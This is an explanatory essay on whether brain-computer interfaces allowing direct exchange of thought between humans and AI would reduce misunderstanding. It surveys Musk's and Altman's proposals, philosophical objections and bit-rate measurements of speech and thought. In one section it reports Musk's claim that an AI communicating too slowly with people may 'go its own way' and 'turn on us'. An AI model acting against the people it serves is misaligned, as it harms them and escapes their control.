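# Direct exchange of thought between humans and AI, and whether it would reduce misunderstanding

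## What direct exchange of thought means and who has proposed it

Direct exchange of thought is the idea that people, and perhaps AI systems, could pass what they have in mind to one another without putting it into speech or writing. Its best-known modern version comes from Elon Musk. In 2017 he was starting Neuralink, a company that makes brain-computer interfaces (devices that record brain activity for a computer, stimulate the brain from a computer, or do both). He explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban, who set them out in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk told Urban that language results from running "a compression algorithm on thought". He said that the speaker compresses a concept into words, the listener decompresses them, and meaning is lost at both steps. Two people with brain interfaces, he said, could instead have "uncompressed direct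 conceptual communication".

Musk was promising several things, the plainest of which was speed. People now type ideas into their machines with two thumbs, and he thought a direct link could improve on that "by many orders of magnitude". Urban pictures information as a milkshake and language as a coffee stirrer people try to drink it through. But a chart in the same essay, from the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, puts thinking itself at 30 bits per second. If that figure is roughly right, a very fast link would have little conscious thought to carry, and users would have to fill it with something else, such as what they see and hear.

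Proponents also promise greater precision. Urban gives the example of someone describing a horror film. The viewer has a very particular impression of it but only "scary", "creepy" and a few other words to express it, so they pick the nearest one, and the listener fills in the rest from memories of other films. A longer description would help but takes time. Musk also hoped to make the listener's task easier. He said that someone decoding a sentence is also trying to "model the other person's mind state" to guess which concept the words came from. Receiving the whole concept directly would spare the listener much of this guessing. A device could easily provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, one that typed out a person's inner speech at ten times the usual speed would be no more precise than typing.

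Urban asked whether everyone could then know what he was thinking. Musk said they could not, because "you would have to will it", much as people have to will their mouths to talk.

### Earlier and later proposals

The wish to exchange thoughts directly is older than the electronics meant to fulfill it. In an 1884 letter to the Society for Psychical Research, a British body that investigated telepathy, Mark Twain said he had long been interested in "mental telegraphy", which he believed already happened. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook users in 2015 that he expected people one day to send each other full, rich thoughts using technology. In a later interview with Urban, he was more guarded, hoping for "some progress towards thinking things to computers" within 25 years.

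Musk has been less guarded. Jones's *Silicon Telepathy* quotes him repeating the compression argument on Joe Rogan's podcast and predicting that people will soon speak only "for sentimental reasons". In 2017 he told Urban that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review responded with an article titled *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*. That period has nearly run out, and only about a hundred people in the world have received an implanted interface in clinical trials, at least 21 of them Neuralink's volunteers, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

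Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a looser idea than Musk's in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". The Debrief quotes him as saying that the merge of humans and machines could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Such a friendship would not require direct exchange of thought, because people and chatbots can communicate in words.

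Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a research company that aims to develop brain-computer interfaces. It announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists no other funding round for the company. Its long-term mission, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), is to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs says on its hiring page that its interfaces will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes".

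The founders explained the method in an interview, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. An electrode picks up only the neurons close to it, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and still resolve detail of about a hundred microns. Ultrasound alone gives a weak signal of what neurons are doing, so the company wants to give neurons proteins that would make their activity easier to detect. A gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. Trials on patients come first, and Alex Blania, another co-founder, said the work "will probably take many years". In October 2026, Infobae reported that the company had still not said publicly what applications it would offer.

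OpenAI expects AI software to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". That is the closest its statement or the founders' interview comes to a promise of telepathy or of fewer misunderstandings. It is still quite far from Musk's picture, because software that works from noisy signals has to guess what someone means, as a listener does.

### Why Musk and Altman tie the idea to AI

Musk expects AI to far surpass human intelligence, and he thinks slow communication makes this more dangerous. He told Wait But Why that an AI will go its own way if people communicate too slowly for it, and that the more "other" it is, the more likely it is to turn on us. He thinks that with enough bandwidth, the AI would become another layer of a person's mind, on top of the cortex and the older emotional parts of the brain, and people would experience its conclusions as their own. Otherwise, he expects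 humans to become useless or something like house cats, and he considers the house cat outcome a good one. Urban objected that even with an implant, a person would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

In a 2017 post, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His tone has since changed, and The Nation (2026) contrasts that post with his recent talk of tools to "augment and elevate people". Blania gave a milder motive, telling Core Memory that a brain interface matters as much as artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) because it would make the technology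 meaningful to people.

These arguments are mostly about power and control, and only indirectly about misunderstanding. A faster link might let a person correct an AI sooner, or let the AI detect more of what the person wants, but it would not by itself give the two the same aims. Expecting shared aims requires the further assumption that an AI which a person experiences as part of themselves will also act as part of them. Musk compares this to the relationship between the cortex and the nearby brain regions involved in emotion, but he offers the comparison as an analogy rather than as evidence.

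### Internal states in a brain and in a language model

Direct exchange of thought would transfer an internal state, which is the pattern of activity in a brain or an AI model at a given moment, before it becomes speech, text or action. Calling an AI's internal state a "thought" is shorthand and implies nothing about whether the AI is conscious. In a brain, the pattern consists of which of its roughly 86 billion neurons are firing electrical pulses, and how fast. A part of the pattern that stands for something, such as a face, a plan or a belief, is called a representation. At any moment, most of what a person knows is stored inactive in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and it becomes part of the pattern only when something triggers it.

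Present instruments record very little of this activity. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has a reason to stress what electrodes miss, because it is building an ultrasound device and aims for "a telepathic future".

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the list, drawing on the lists for the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

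Something like Musk's compression happens when a language model picks a token. Suppose the model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, so the state is nearly 4,000 times as large. This ratio measures storage rather than meaning, since many of the state's bits may be redundant or useless to any reader. Still, an engineer with access to the model can read every number exactly and copy it elsewhere, which nobody can do with a brain.

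### The four links

Suppose a person asks an AI to "tidy up" a shared folder, and the AI deletes the drafts. A direct link might have helped at any of several points, and each would need different equipment.

A link from person to AI would record the person's brain activity as they made the request. A decoder, a program trained to turn such recordings into words, images or commands, would then pass on more than the two words. According to R&D World, Altman has talked of thinking a thought and getting a ChatGPT response. Such a device only has to read from the brain, because the answer can appear on a screen.

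A link from AI to person has to write into the brain, and more ambitious versions have to write more deeply. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam discussed a range of possibilities with Urban. In the simplest, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. In a more ambitious version, the person knows the answer as if remembering it. In the most ambitious, they understand something complex, such as the whole of *Moby-Dick*, as if they had read it. Naam thought this last version would take a very long time to arrive, if it ever did. In the case of the folder, even text in the mind's eye ("about to delete 14 drafts") would have been enough, but so would a message on the screen.

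A link from person to person, which Musk described when he spoke of two brain interfaces, must both read from one brain and write to the other. A colleague who had shared the folder owner's idea of tidiness could have given the AI a better instruction. A link from AI to AI involves no brain. The assistant that received the request might hand the deleting and moving to another model and pass on its hidden states instead of a written instruction. Researchers can test this link literally, because the states are files of numbers. A result from two programs may or may not apply to two people, or to a person and a program, depending on the result.

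### What "uncompressed" could mean

Musk's phrase covers at least three operations. One is sending the raw state, a copy of the activity in the sender. In the folder case, that would be all the person's neural firing while picturing the result they wanted, including the firing caused by hunger and street noise. Urban imagines something close to this when a hiker connects her retina to her husband's visual cortex so that he sees the view.

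Another is sending a concept without words. A device extracts the part of the state that matters, such as the idea of a folder with the drafts moved to an archive, and delivers it in a form the receiver can use. Musk seems to have meant this by "conceptual". It would skip language, but it would still seem to involve compression, because the device has to select what belongs to the concept and what to leave out, as a speaker does when choosing words.

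A device might also send words faster, by decoding the sentence a person is about to say. Urban warns readers against imagining thought communication as voices in the head, so neither he nor Musk would be satisfied with this. It would still help someone who cannot speak. But it would not make an instruction like "tidy up" any clearer, so an AI could still delete drafts the person wanted to keep.

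### Why the drafts disappeared

The request could have failed for quite different reasons, and from the outside they all look alike.

| Cause of misunderstanding | What goes wrong | In the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Channel loss | The message carries less than the sender had in mind | The person pictured the drafts in an archive and typed only "tidy up" |
| Format mismatch | Sender and receiver encode the same content differently | The person and the AI can both represent "archive the drafts", but the AI misreads the person's brain signal for it |
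| Concept mismatch | The receiver lacks the sender's concept or has a different one | The person means a folder where things are easy to find; the AI's representation of "tidy" is closer to "few files" |
| Missing context | The receiver lacks background that the sender takes for granted | A colleague needs the drafts on Monday, as the whole office knows |
| Limited self-knowledge | The sender does not know, or has not settled, what they think or want | The person gave the drafts no thought until they were gone |
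| Insincerity | The sender intends the misunderstanding | The person wanted a rival's drafts gone and chose a vague phrase so as to blame the AI |

Channel loss is the problem that more bandwidth seems most likely to fix. If the person's mental picture of the archive had been sent with the request, the AI would have had what it needed. But even in this case, a dozen more typed words would have been enough, so part of what the person gains is saved effort.

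Format mismatch may well get worse, because a link that drops words also drops the common code that ordinary language gives both sides. Something has to replace that code, presumably a mapping, which is a learned function that converts one system's representations into the other's. The effect on concept mismatch is hard to predict. A richer signal might convey the person's own sense of "tidy", or the AI might match that sense to the nearest thing it already represents, as Urban's listener does with "scary".

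A direct link could supply missing context only if that context is active in the sender's brain. Someone who isn't thinking about Monday's deadline when they make a request has no active representation of it to send, however wide the channel. A preference the person hasn't formed yet can't be sent either, although a device might detect a hesitation they had missed, and the AI could then ask about it. Under Musk's rule that a sender must will each message, people could lie as freely as before. A link without that rule would catch some liars, but everyone else would lose privacy.

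The benefit of a wider channel therefore depends heavily on what share of misunderstandings comes from information lost in the channel. Musk blames compression but does not estimate that share.

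## Arguments about whether a thought can be sent without a shared language

Musk assumes that a thought exists in the speaker's head before the words do, and that a listener could use the thought without the words. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have disputed both assumptions, mostly by reasoning about what a thought is. Some claim that no device could ever do what Musk describes, but most of their arguments support only the weaker claim that the two parties would have to learn to use the link or would need a good deal in common beforehand. A few arguments do identify a permanent limit, but it applies to speech as well.

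### Brains without a common format

The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the philosopher Andy Clark have a name for the direct transfer of thoughts between minds: "good old-fashioned telepathy". Lupyan and Clark, in *Super-cooperators*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, compare it with email. When Bob emails Alice a photo, it opens on her computer only because engineers agreed beforehand on how to encode letters, pass messages between machines and store pictures. Nobody has agreed on anything like that for brains. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

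1. A pattern of brain activity is useful to a receiver only if the receiver's brain can interpret its format.
2. Brains have no common format for thoughts.
3. So if a device copied Bob's pattern into Alice's brain, she would not understand it.

Lupyan and Clark give the example of Bob, who wants truffle risotto. They see no reason to think that the neural activity behind this wish would make sense to anyone else, and they aren't sure that Bob himself could interpret it a year later. Bob can still tell Alice what he wants, because both of them have learned English. Lupyan and Clark think that people make their thoughts match largely by talking, and that people tend to suppose, mistakenly, that language works because their thoughts already match.

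The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on the book, summarises his argument that "downloading" from one brain to another seems infeasible because brains have no standard format for representing concepts. Bostrom thought that the neurons involved in a concept depend on a person's experiences and genes, and on chance. He argued that people therefore have to break their thoughts into symbols that both sides interpret by the same convention, which he saw as the job of language.

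Lupyan and Clark consider three ways to supply the missing format. First, a device could turn Bob's thought into English and send the words. This might work, but Alice would have to know English, and they call the result "a fancy form of texting". Second, a computer could convert everyone's brain activity into one universal code. They can imagine this for very general states, such as the difference between enthusiasm and indifference, and perhaps for mental images, but they don't see how it would work for arbitrary thoughts. Third, the two people could agree in advance that certain patterns stand for certain meanings, as participants did in two brain-to-brain experiments in 2014. In a setup like one of those, a sender could spell "hello" in Morse code by imagining different movements. But both people would have to learn that code, and they already have one in the language they learned as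 infants.

One reply is that a mapping could convert one brain's format into the other's. Engineers might show Alice and Bob the same few thousand pictures, record their brain activity, and train the mapping to predict Alice's brain activity from Bob's. If the mapping also worked for pictures it wasn't trained on, it would have captured something general about how the two formats relate.

Bostrom anticipated this reply. He thought an interface that could translate between two brains in real time would probably be as hard to build as human-level AI. This is an argument about difficulty, and an odd one to use against Musk, because the AI Musk expects could do the translating.

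A more serious problem is getting the training examples. Engineers can show both people the same picture, but they can't show them the same wish for risotto, or the same belief that a colleague needs the drafts on Monday. To collect examples of those, they would probably have to ask people what they were thinking, and people would answer in words. Setting up the exchange would then require language, even if the exchange itself did not. The mapping also needs a corresponding concept in Alice's brain. If she has never tasted truffles, a perfect conversion of format would still leave a concept mismatch.

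The format argument is a good reason to think that connecting two brains without training would not produce understanding, but it doesn't rule out a trained link. How much training the link would need depends on how similarly different brains and AI models represent things, which researchers can measure. The argument is weaker still for a link from a person to an AI, because engineers can keep retraining the AI on one person's recordings for as long as that person is willing to be recorded.

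### Words as containers

Musk's description of speech as compression and decompression resembles the way people ordinarily talk about communication. English speakers "put" thoughts into words, "get" ideas "across" and complain that someone's words are "hollow". The linguist Michael Reddy counted about 140 expressions of this kind in *The conduit metaphor*, first published in 1979. Grady, in *The "Conduit Metaphor" Revisited*, describes the underlying idea as an association between communicating and sending packages. Reddy thought the idea was misleading because only sounds or marks pass between people, and the listener has to build the meaning out of what is already in their own head.

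Reddy illustrated this with a story about people who live in sealed-off environments and can only pass each other drawings. Alex, who lives among trees, designs a wooden rake and sends out the plan. A neighbour who lives among rocks builds it out of stone, finds it very heavy, decides it must be for digging up rocks, and ends up with a two-pronged pickaxe. He sends back his own drawing, but Alex can't see much use for it. The two can eventually work out what the other meant, but only after many laborious exchanges. Reddy then imagined a machine that would make an exact replica of the rake appear next door when Alex pressed a button. In his view, people who speak of words as containers speak as if they had that machine.

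Musk is in effect proposing to build a technology that copies thoughts directly. Reddy's argument therefore counts against Musk's account of how speech works now, but it leaves open whether such a technology could copy what speech cannot.

William Benzon has written about brain-to-brain links on and off since 2002. In "Meaning Is Not a Payload", a section of his blog post *Direct brain-to-brain communication, redux* (2026), he argues that a link would have nothing to copy, because people create meaning by acting in the world and with one another, and no finished "pure thought" exists before that activity. He thinks people who expect neural impulses to contain meaning are repeating the mistake of thinking that words do.

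Taken strictly, this claim seems too strong, because people can think without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that either ability can survive damage to the other. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a brain injury, can still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. Other people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning. Benzon could answer that the patients with aphasia had talked for decades before their injury. That is a fair point about how people come to have thoughts, but it does not show that a thought they already have is nothing until they express it.

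Some thoughts may depend on words more than others. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) suggest that language probably lets people have thoughts they otherwise could not or would not have, and one of their examples is exact number. If so, the thought that a folder holds exactly 14 drafts is partly made of language, and a device that removed the words would have less to send.

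A mental image is the best candidate for something that could be sent without negotiation. If the neighbour in Reddy's story had received the rake itself, he would not have built a pickaxe, but he might still have wondered what the rake was for, since he has no leaves to clear. Receiving it would have prevented the loss in transmission without supplying the missing context. The same is true of sending the AI a picture of the archived drafts.

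Benzon is probably right that meaning needs a history of shared practice, but people can acquire much of that history before they meet. Two strangers who both know chess can understand a diagram of a position without discussing what a bishop is. His argument shows that both sides need a background, but not that they must negotiate every message from scratch.

People who exchanged thoughts by direct copying would still have to negotiate some messages, and copying alone wouldn't let them do that. *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency* (Dingemanse, 2017) argues that designers of these interfaces take too narrow a view of language. Language lets people choose which of their thoughts to make public, check what someone meant, and agree or object. Adding a telephone would be the simplest way to let someone ask about a copied thought that puzzled them.

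### Telling one's own brain activity from someone else's

Benzon has another argument, which would rule out direct exchange between brains even if everyone had the same concepts. In *Direct Brain-to-Brain Thought Transfer* (2020), he imagines that engineers have solved the practical problems and run millions of connections between two brains. He then argues:

1. Neural impulses are all alike, wherever they come from.
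2. To receive a message, a brain must be able to distinguish the sender's impulses from its own.
3. It has no means of doing so.
4. So the two brains could not communicate, and the more likely result would be confusion.

Benzon adds in *On the incoherence of the idea of brain-to-brain thought transfer* (2021) that ordinary speech doesn't have this problem, because people know who they are talking to and can easily tell the other person's words from their own.

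The first premise is true, but it is also true of the impulses that reach the brain from the eyes and ears. An impulse in the optic nerve has no label connecting it with light. The brain can use it because it arrives along particular fibres and changes predictably when the eyes move. Signals from an implant would also arrive at particular places. They would be harder, though not necessarily impossible, to sort out, because the neurons that the implant stimulates also fire without it.

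In his 2026 post, Benzon replies that the senses have an anchor that a foreign brain lacks. When people move, their brains keep a copy of the command to move and can use it to tell which changes they caused. He accepts that brains can learn to use new signals, as people do when they control a prosthetic limb, but says this requires a loop. Someone learning to move a cursor by brain activity tries something, sees where the cursor goes and adjusts. A link between brains would have no agreed goal and no test of success, so in his view "learning has nothing to converge on".

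Lupyan and Clark imagine engineers opening a two-way channel between people at a young age, without telling them what any signal means. The pair grow up doing things together, such as school assignments and moving couches. Suppose Bob receives a certain pattern whenever Alice is about to lift her end of a couch. The couch tips unless he lifts at the same moment, so with repetition he could learn that the pattern goes with her lifting and not with his. He wouldn't need to share her concepts or know how the effort feels to her. Lupyan and Clark say this would be more like learning to juggle or dance than like learning a language.

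This answers most of Benzon's objection. His objection holds for a link that leaves two people with nothing to do together, but a shared task supplies the goal and feedback he says are missing. He had come close to accepting this in *Like I've been saying all along, minds are built from the inside*, his 2023 response to Lupyan and Clark's essay. There he insisted mainly that coordination through such a channel would have to be learned, which Lupyan and Clark had already said.

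Nobody knows whether linking two brains directly would work in practice. Lupyan and Clark say that, as far as they know, no one has tried it on humans or any other animal. As evidence, they cite devices that add a sense. The NorthSense, worn on the chest, vibrates briefly when its wearer turns towards magnetic north, and users report that they soon just know which way home is. A camera connected to an electrical grid on the tongue can help blind people recognise objects after a lot of practice. Unlike magnetic north, however, a linked brain would keep changing, partly in response to the brain it was linked to.

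It is also unclear how much Alice and Bob would gain. Bostrom pointed out that if a brain can learn to interpret a new stream of signals, a device could show that stream to the eyes instead. By his figure, the retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and the large visual cortex is already suited to interpreting them. Even without a device, Bob can see Alice's shoulders move before she lifts.

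The philosopher Paul Churchland was much more hopeful. He noted that a cable of about 200 million fibres already joins the two hemispheres of each person's brain. Counting one bit per fibre per second, he estimated its capacity at 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People born without the cable often manage well, which suggested to him that the hemispheres learn to use whatever connections they have. He asked why two brains couldn't learn to do the same, and imagined what a wireless link might do for hockey teams, ballet companies and groups of researchers. Lupyan and Clark think that the linked hockey team might play better, but they doubt that the players would share one another's thoughts.

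The brain's hemispheres offer Churchland some support. The impulses that cross between them are as alike as any others, yet the hemispheres evidently communicate, so Benzon's first premise alone can't rule out communication. But the hemispheres also grow up together in one body and share its experiences. Two hockey players who got their implants at 25 would have much less shared experience to draw on.

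Benzon's worry about confusion remains even if the brain can learn to use the signals. If Alice is frightened, Bob might feel afraid and look for a reason in his own surroundings. Musk hopes for a similar effect, in which people experience an AI's conclusions as their own. A person who can't tell that a conclusion came from the AI has no particular reason to ask what the AI meant by it.

### Comparing meanings across two minds

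Churchland's view of concepts led him to expect that linked players would understand each other better than words allow. He treats the firing rate of each neuron as one dimension of a space, so the activity of three neurons is a point in three dimensions, and the activity of a million is a point in a million. A concept is a region of that space, and things that a person regards as similar lie close together. On this "state-space" view, a sentence is something like the shadow of a solid object, which shows a little of the object's shape and leaves out most of it.

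The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say that two people mean the same thing. Their target was holism, which Block (1998), in *Holism*, defines for beliefs as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Applied to direct exchange, the difficulty is this:

1. What a person means by "draft" depends on everything else they believe about drafts, and on everything connected with those beliefs.
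2. No two people have all the same beliefs.
3. So no two people mean exactly the same by "draft", and a thought about drafts can't arrive with the content it had when it left.

Fodor and Lepore considered it absurd to conclude that people can't share thoughts, and they blamed holism for that conclusion. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, they attack the related theory that a concept's meaning is its role in a person's reasoning. They argue that the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but what someone infers on hearing of a brown cow also depends on their beliefs about brown cows, such as a belief that they are dangerous. If Fodor and Lepore are right, two people who disagreed about almost everything could still share a concept, and the argument against exact transfer would lose its first premise.

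A holist can reply that meanings only have to be similar. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) concedes that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it avoids them in practice. Fodor and Lepore asked what "similar" could mean here. If two people have similar concepts because they share most of their beliefs, we must first determine which beliefs they share, which is the original problem. Churchland's spaces raise the same problem. Alice and Bob have different neurons, and different numbers of them, so asking whether a point in her space is near a point in his makes no sense until someone has matched up the dimensions.

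Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way round the matching, and Churchland adopted it in 1998. Instead of comparing a point in one space with a point in the other, they compared distances within each space. Suppose that two neural networks, A and B, each receive the same *n* colours. Colour *i* produces the pattern *aᵢ* in A and *bᵢ* in B. The method computes the distance between every pair of patterns in each network:

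d_A(i, j) = ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ and d_B(i, j) = ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖

It then measures how strongly the two sets of distances correlate across all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten colours. If orange lies close to red and far from blue in both networks, and the distances between the other colours also match, the correlation is high, even if one network has three artificial neurons in the relevant layer and the other has ten. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours, varying the number of neurons and the way they encoded the input, and found that the distances were similar across networks.

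This is a good answer to the charge that similarity between two spaces makes no sense, but it is weaker as an account of meaning. The networks were learning the same small task, and a high correlation shows only that the relations among the patterns are alike. Distances alone may also fail to show which point corresponds to which. On a perfectly symmetrical map, for example, each place could be matched with its mirror image without changing any distances. Laakso and Cottrell knew which patterns to pair because they had given both networks the same colours. So the comparison didn't need a shared language, but it did need shared examples, as a learned mapping between Alice and Bob would.

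Even if holism is true and implies that no two people can mean exactly the same thing, that gives no special reason to doubt a direct link, because it would also mean that nobody has ever understood a spoken sentence exactly as the speaker meant it. People still understand speech well enough to buy roughly the groceries they were asked for. A link would be worthwhile if it brought two people's meanings closer together than words do, but philosophical argument can't settle whether it would.

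### Having a copy of a state and knowing what it means

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" gives a reason to be cautious about Musk's proposal, which is appealing partly because it seems to offer a view from inside another mind. Nagel argued that an experience is tied to a point of view, and that people can't take up the point of view of a creature very unlike them. Bats, for example, find their way by sonar. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat. Nagel thought they couldn't learn this from facts about the bat's brain either.

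A brain link would convey more than facts about a bat, because it would put some of the bat's brain activity into a person's head. But the result would depend on how a human brain responds to that activity. Engineers could alter the person's brain until it responded as a bat's does, but the more they altered it, the less of the original person would remain to report the experience. Nagel allowed that people can grasp the character of each other's experiences when they are similar enough, so his argument is weakest for two people with much in common. It would be strongest for a person and an AI, if there is anything it is like to be an AI, which nobody knows. An AI assistant can tidy a folder without settling that question, because it needs to know where the drafts should go, not how losing them would feel.

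Daniel Dennett considered a device much closer to Musk's in his 1988 essay "Quining Qualia". It feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The receiver, with eyes closed, correctly describes everything the sender is looking at, except for reporting a yellow sky and red grass. This seems to prove that the two people see colours differently, until a technician reinserts the plug upside down and the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. Dennett asked which way up the plug should go. The only way to decide is to adjust the device until the two people's reports agree, so the device can't independently check those reports.

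Dennett was arguing against the idea that experiences have private qualities that someone could compare between people. Anyone building a device to send thoughts would also have to decide which of its settings were faithful. They could do so with a limited number of examples, such as a hundred colours, and then use the device to send another colour that neither person had a name for. His argument therefore rules out independent proof that two people have the same experience, but not a device that helps them communicate.

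W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked the more basic question of how anyone works out what another person means. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine thought that the linguist could make any of these translations work by adjusting the rest of the dictionary, and that no further fact would settle which was right. An engineer who finds a pattern of brain activity that appears whenever someone sees a rabbit is in much the same position, because the recording would not come with a translation.

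Davidson advised interpreters to assume that a speaker is right about most things. What people say depends both on what they mean and on what they believe, and an interpreter can't discover either one first. By assuming that someone who sees a rabbit usually believes a rabbit is there, the interpreter can start to connect words with things and later identify particular mistakes. Again, the method needs a world that both people can see.

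These philosophers help explain why having a copy of a state is different from knowing what it means to its owner. Suppose a device gives Alice an exact copy of Bob's brain activity as he thinks about his drafts. Bob once lost a manuscript, and the thought makes him uneasy. His memory of the loss lies mostly in the strengths of the connections between his neurons, so the device doesn't copy it. In Alice, the same activity passes through different connections and may call up something else, or nothing. The device could in principle copy the connections too, but that would turn Alice into a second Bob, and she would no longer be there to understand him.

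Donald Davidson thought that even a complete physical copy of a person might not share that person's thoughts. In a 1987 paper, he imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a replica of him. The replica would go to his house and greet his friends, and nobody would notice the difference. Davidson said that it would not really recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned them by dealing with the things they stood for. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and it hardly matters in practice, since the replica would act exactly as Davidson would. The more ordinary difficulty is that a link between a person and an AI would copy much less than a whole person.

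Engineers can copy a language model's whole hidden state and still not know what any of it represents. To find out, they have to see which texts produce that state and how altering it changes the model's output.

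## Measurements of ordinary conversation: how fast it is and why it fails

Musk's case for a direct link depends on thoughts being much faster than words. Researchers have timed people as they spoke, typed, memorised digits and solved puzzles, and most of their figures suggest that conscious thought is slow too. Others have studied how people misunderstand one another, and faster communication would have done little to prevent many of the misunderstandings they found.

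### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the AI with the shared folder asks whether to archive or delete the drafts, and has no idea which the person wants, the answer gives it one bit. A choice among four equally likely options gives two bits, and a choice among eight gives three.

An answer that the AI could have predicted is worth less. If the person archives drafts nine times out of ten, the answer gives only about 0.47 bits on average, according to the formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948:

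H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. An information rate is the number of bits conveyed per second, so it depends on how fast someone talks and how much of what they say the listener could have guessed.

### Speech at 39 bits per second, behaviour at 10

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading translations of the same short texts in 17 languages. They counted how many syllables each person spoke per second and used large collections of text to estimate how many bits a syllable carries for a listener who knows the syllable before it. Multiplying the two gave an average of about 39 bits per second, with fairly small differences between languages. Japanese speakers produce roughly eight syllables a second at about five bits each, and Vietnamese speakers roughly five at about eight bits each.

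Sign languages seem to convey meaning at a similar rate to spoken ones, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory. This is some reason to think that the tongue doesn't set the limit on that rate.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), gives a lower figure for human behaviour in general. It starts with an expert typist who copies out 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits per second. The same calculation gives 13 bits per second for a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute.

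Speech runs at 39 bits per second by one count and 13 by another. Most of the gap comes from how much context each count uses to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues used only the previous syllable, whereas Shannon's guessers could use everything they had read so far, including what the text was about. Zheng and Meister note that the true rate must therefore be below 39. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts speech at 190 bits per second using a cruder count, which assigns eight bits to every character, as a computer file might.

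Typing and talking both use muscles, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second (65 / 5.5). A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. To estimate the speed of thinking alone, they use the game Twenty Questions. If 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify what someone thought of, the person chose among about a million things in a few seconds, which comes to 10 bits per second or less.

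The rates in the paper's table vary more than its headline figure implies, with reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition at 30 to 50. But a fourfold difference is tiny compared with the gap between these rates and the about 1.6 billion bits per second that the eye's light-sensitive cone cells can transmit.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has made a rough calculation of the information in body movement. Describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with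 ten possible positions each, ten times a second, takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. That is probably too high, because it treats each position as independent of the last, and joints usually move little in a tenth of a second.

The objection is a good one against the claim that the whole brain has a speed limit. It supports Musk's case much less, because nobody needs a colleague's balance corrections to understand what the colleague means. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times that the argument for a limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

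### If thought is slow too

Zheng and Meister predict that a brain interface would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest he use a telephone instead. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that a person's inner life contains far more than they can express in speech. In their view, people have one thought at a time but feel as if they have many at once, because they could have any one of about a thousand in the next second. If they are right, conscious thought could not use the extra speed Musk promised.

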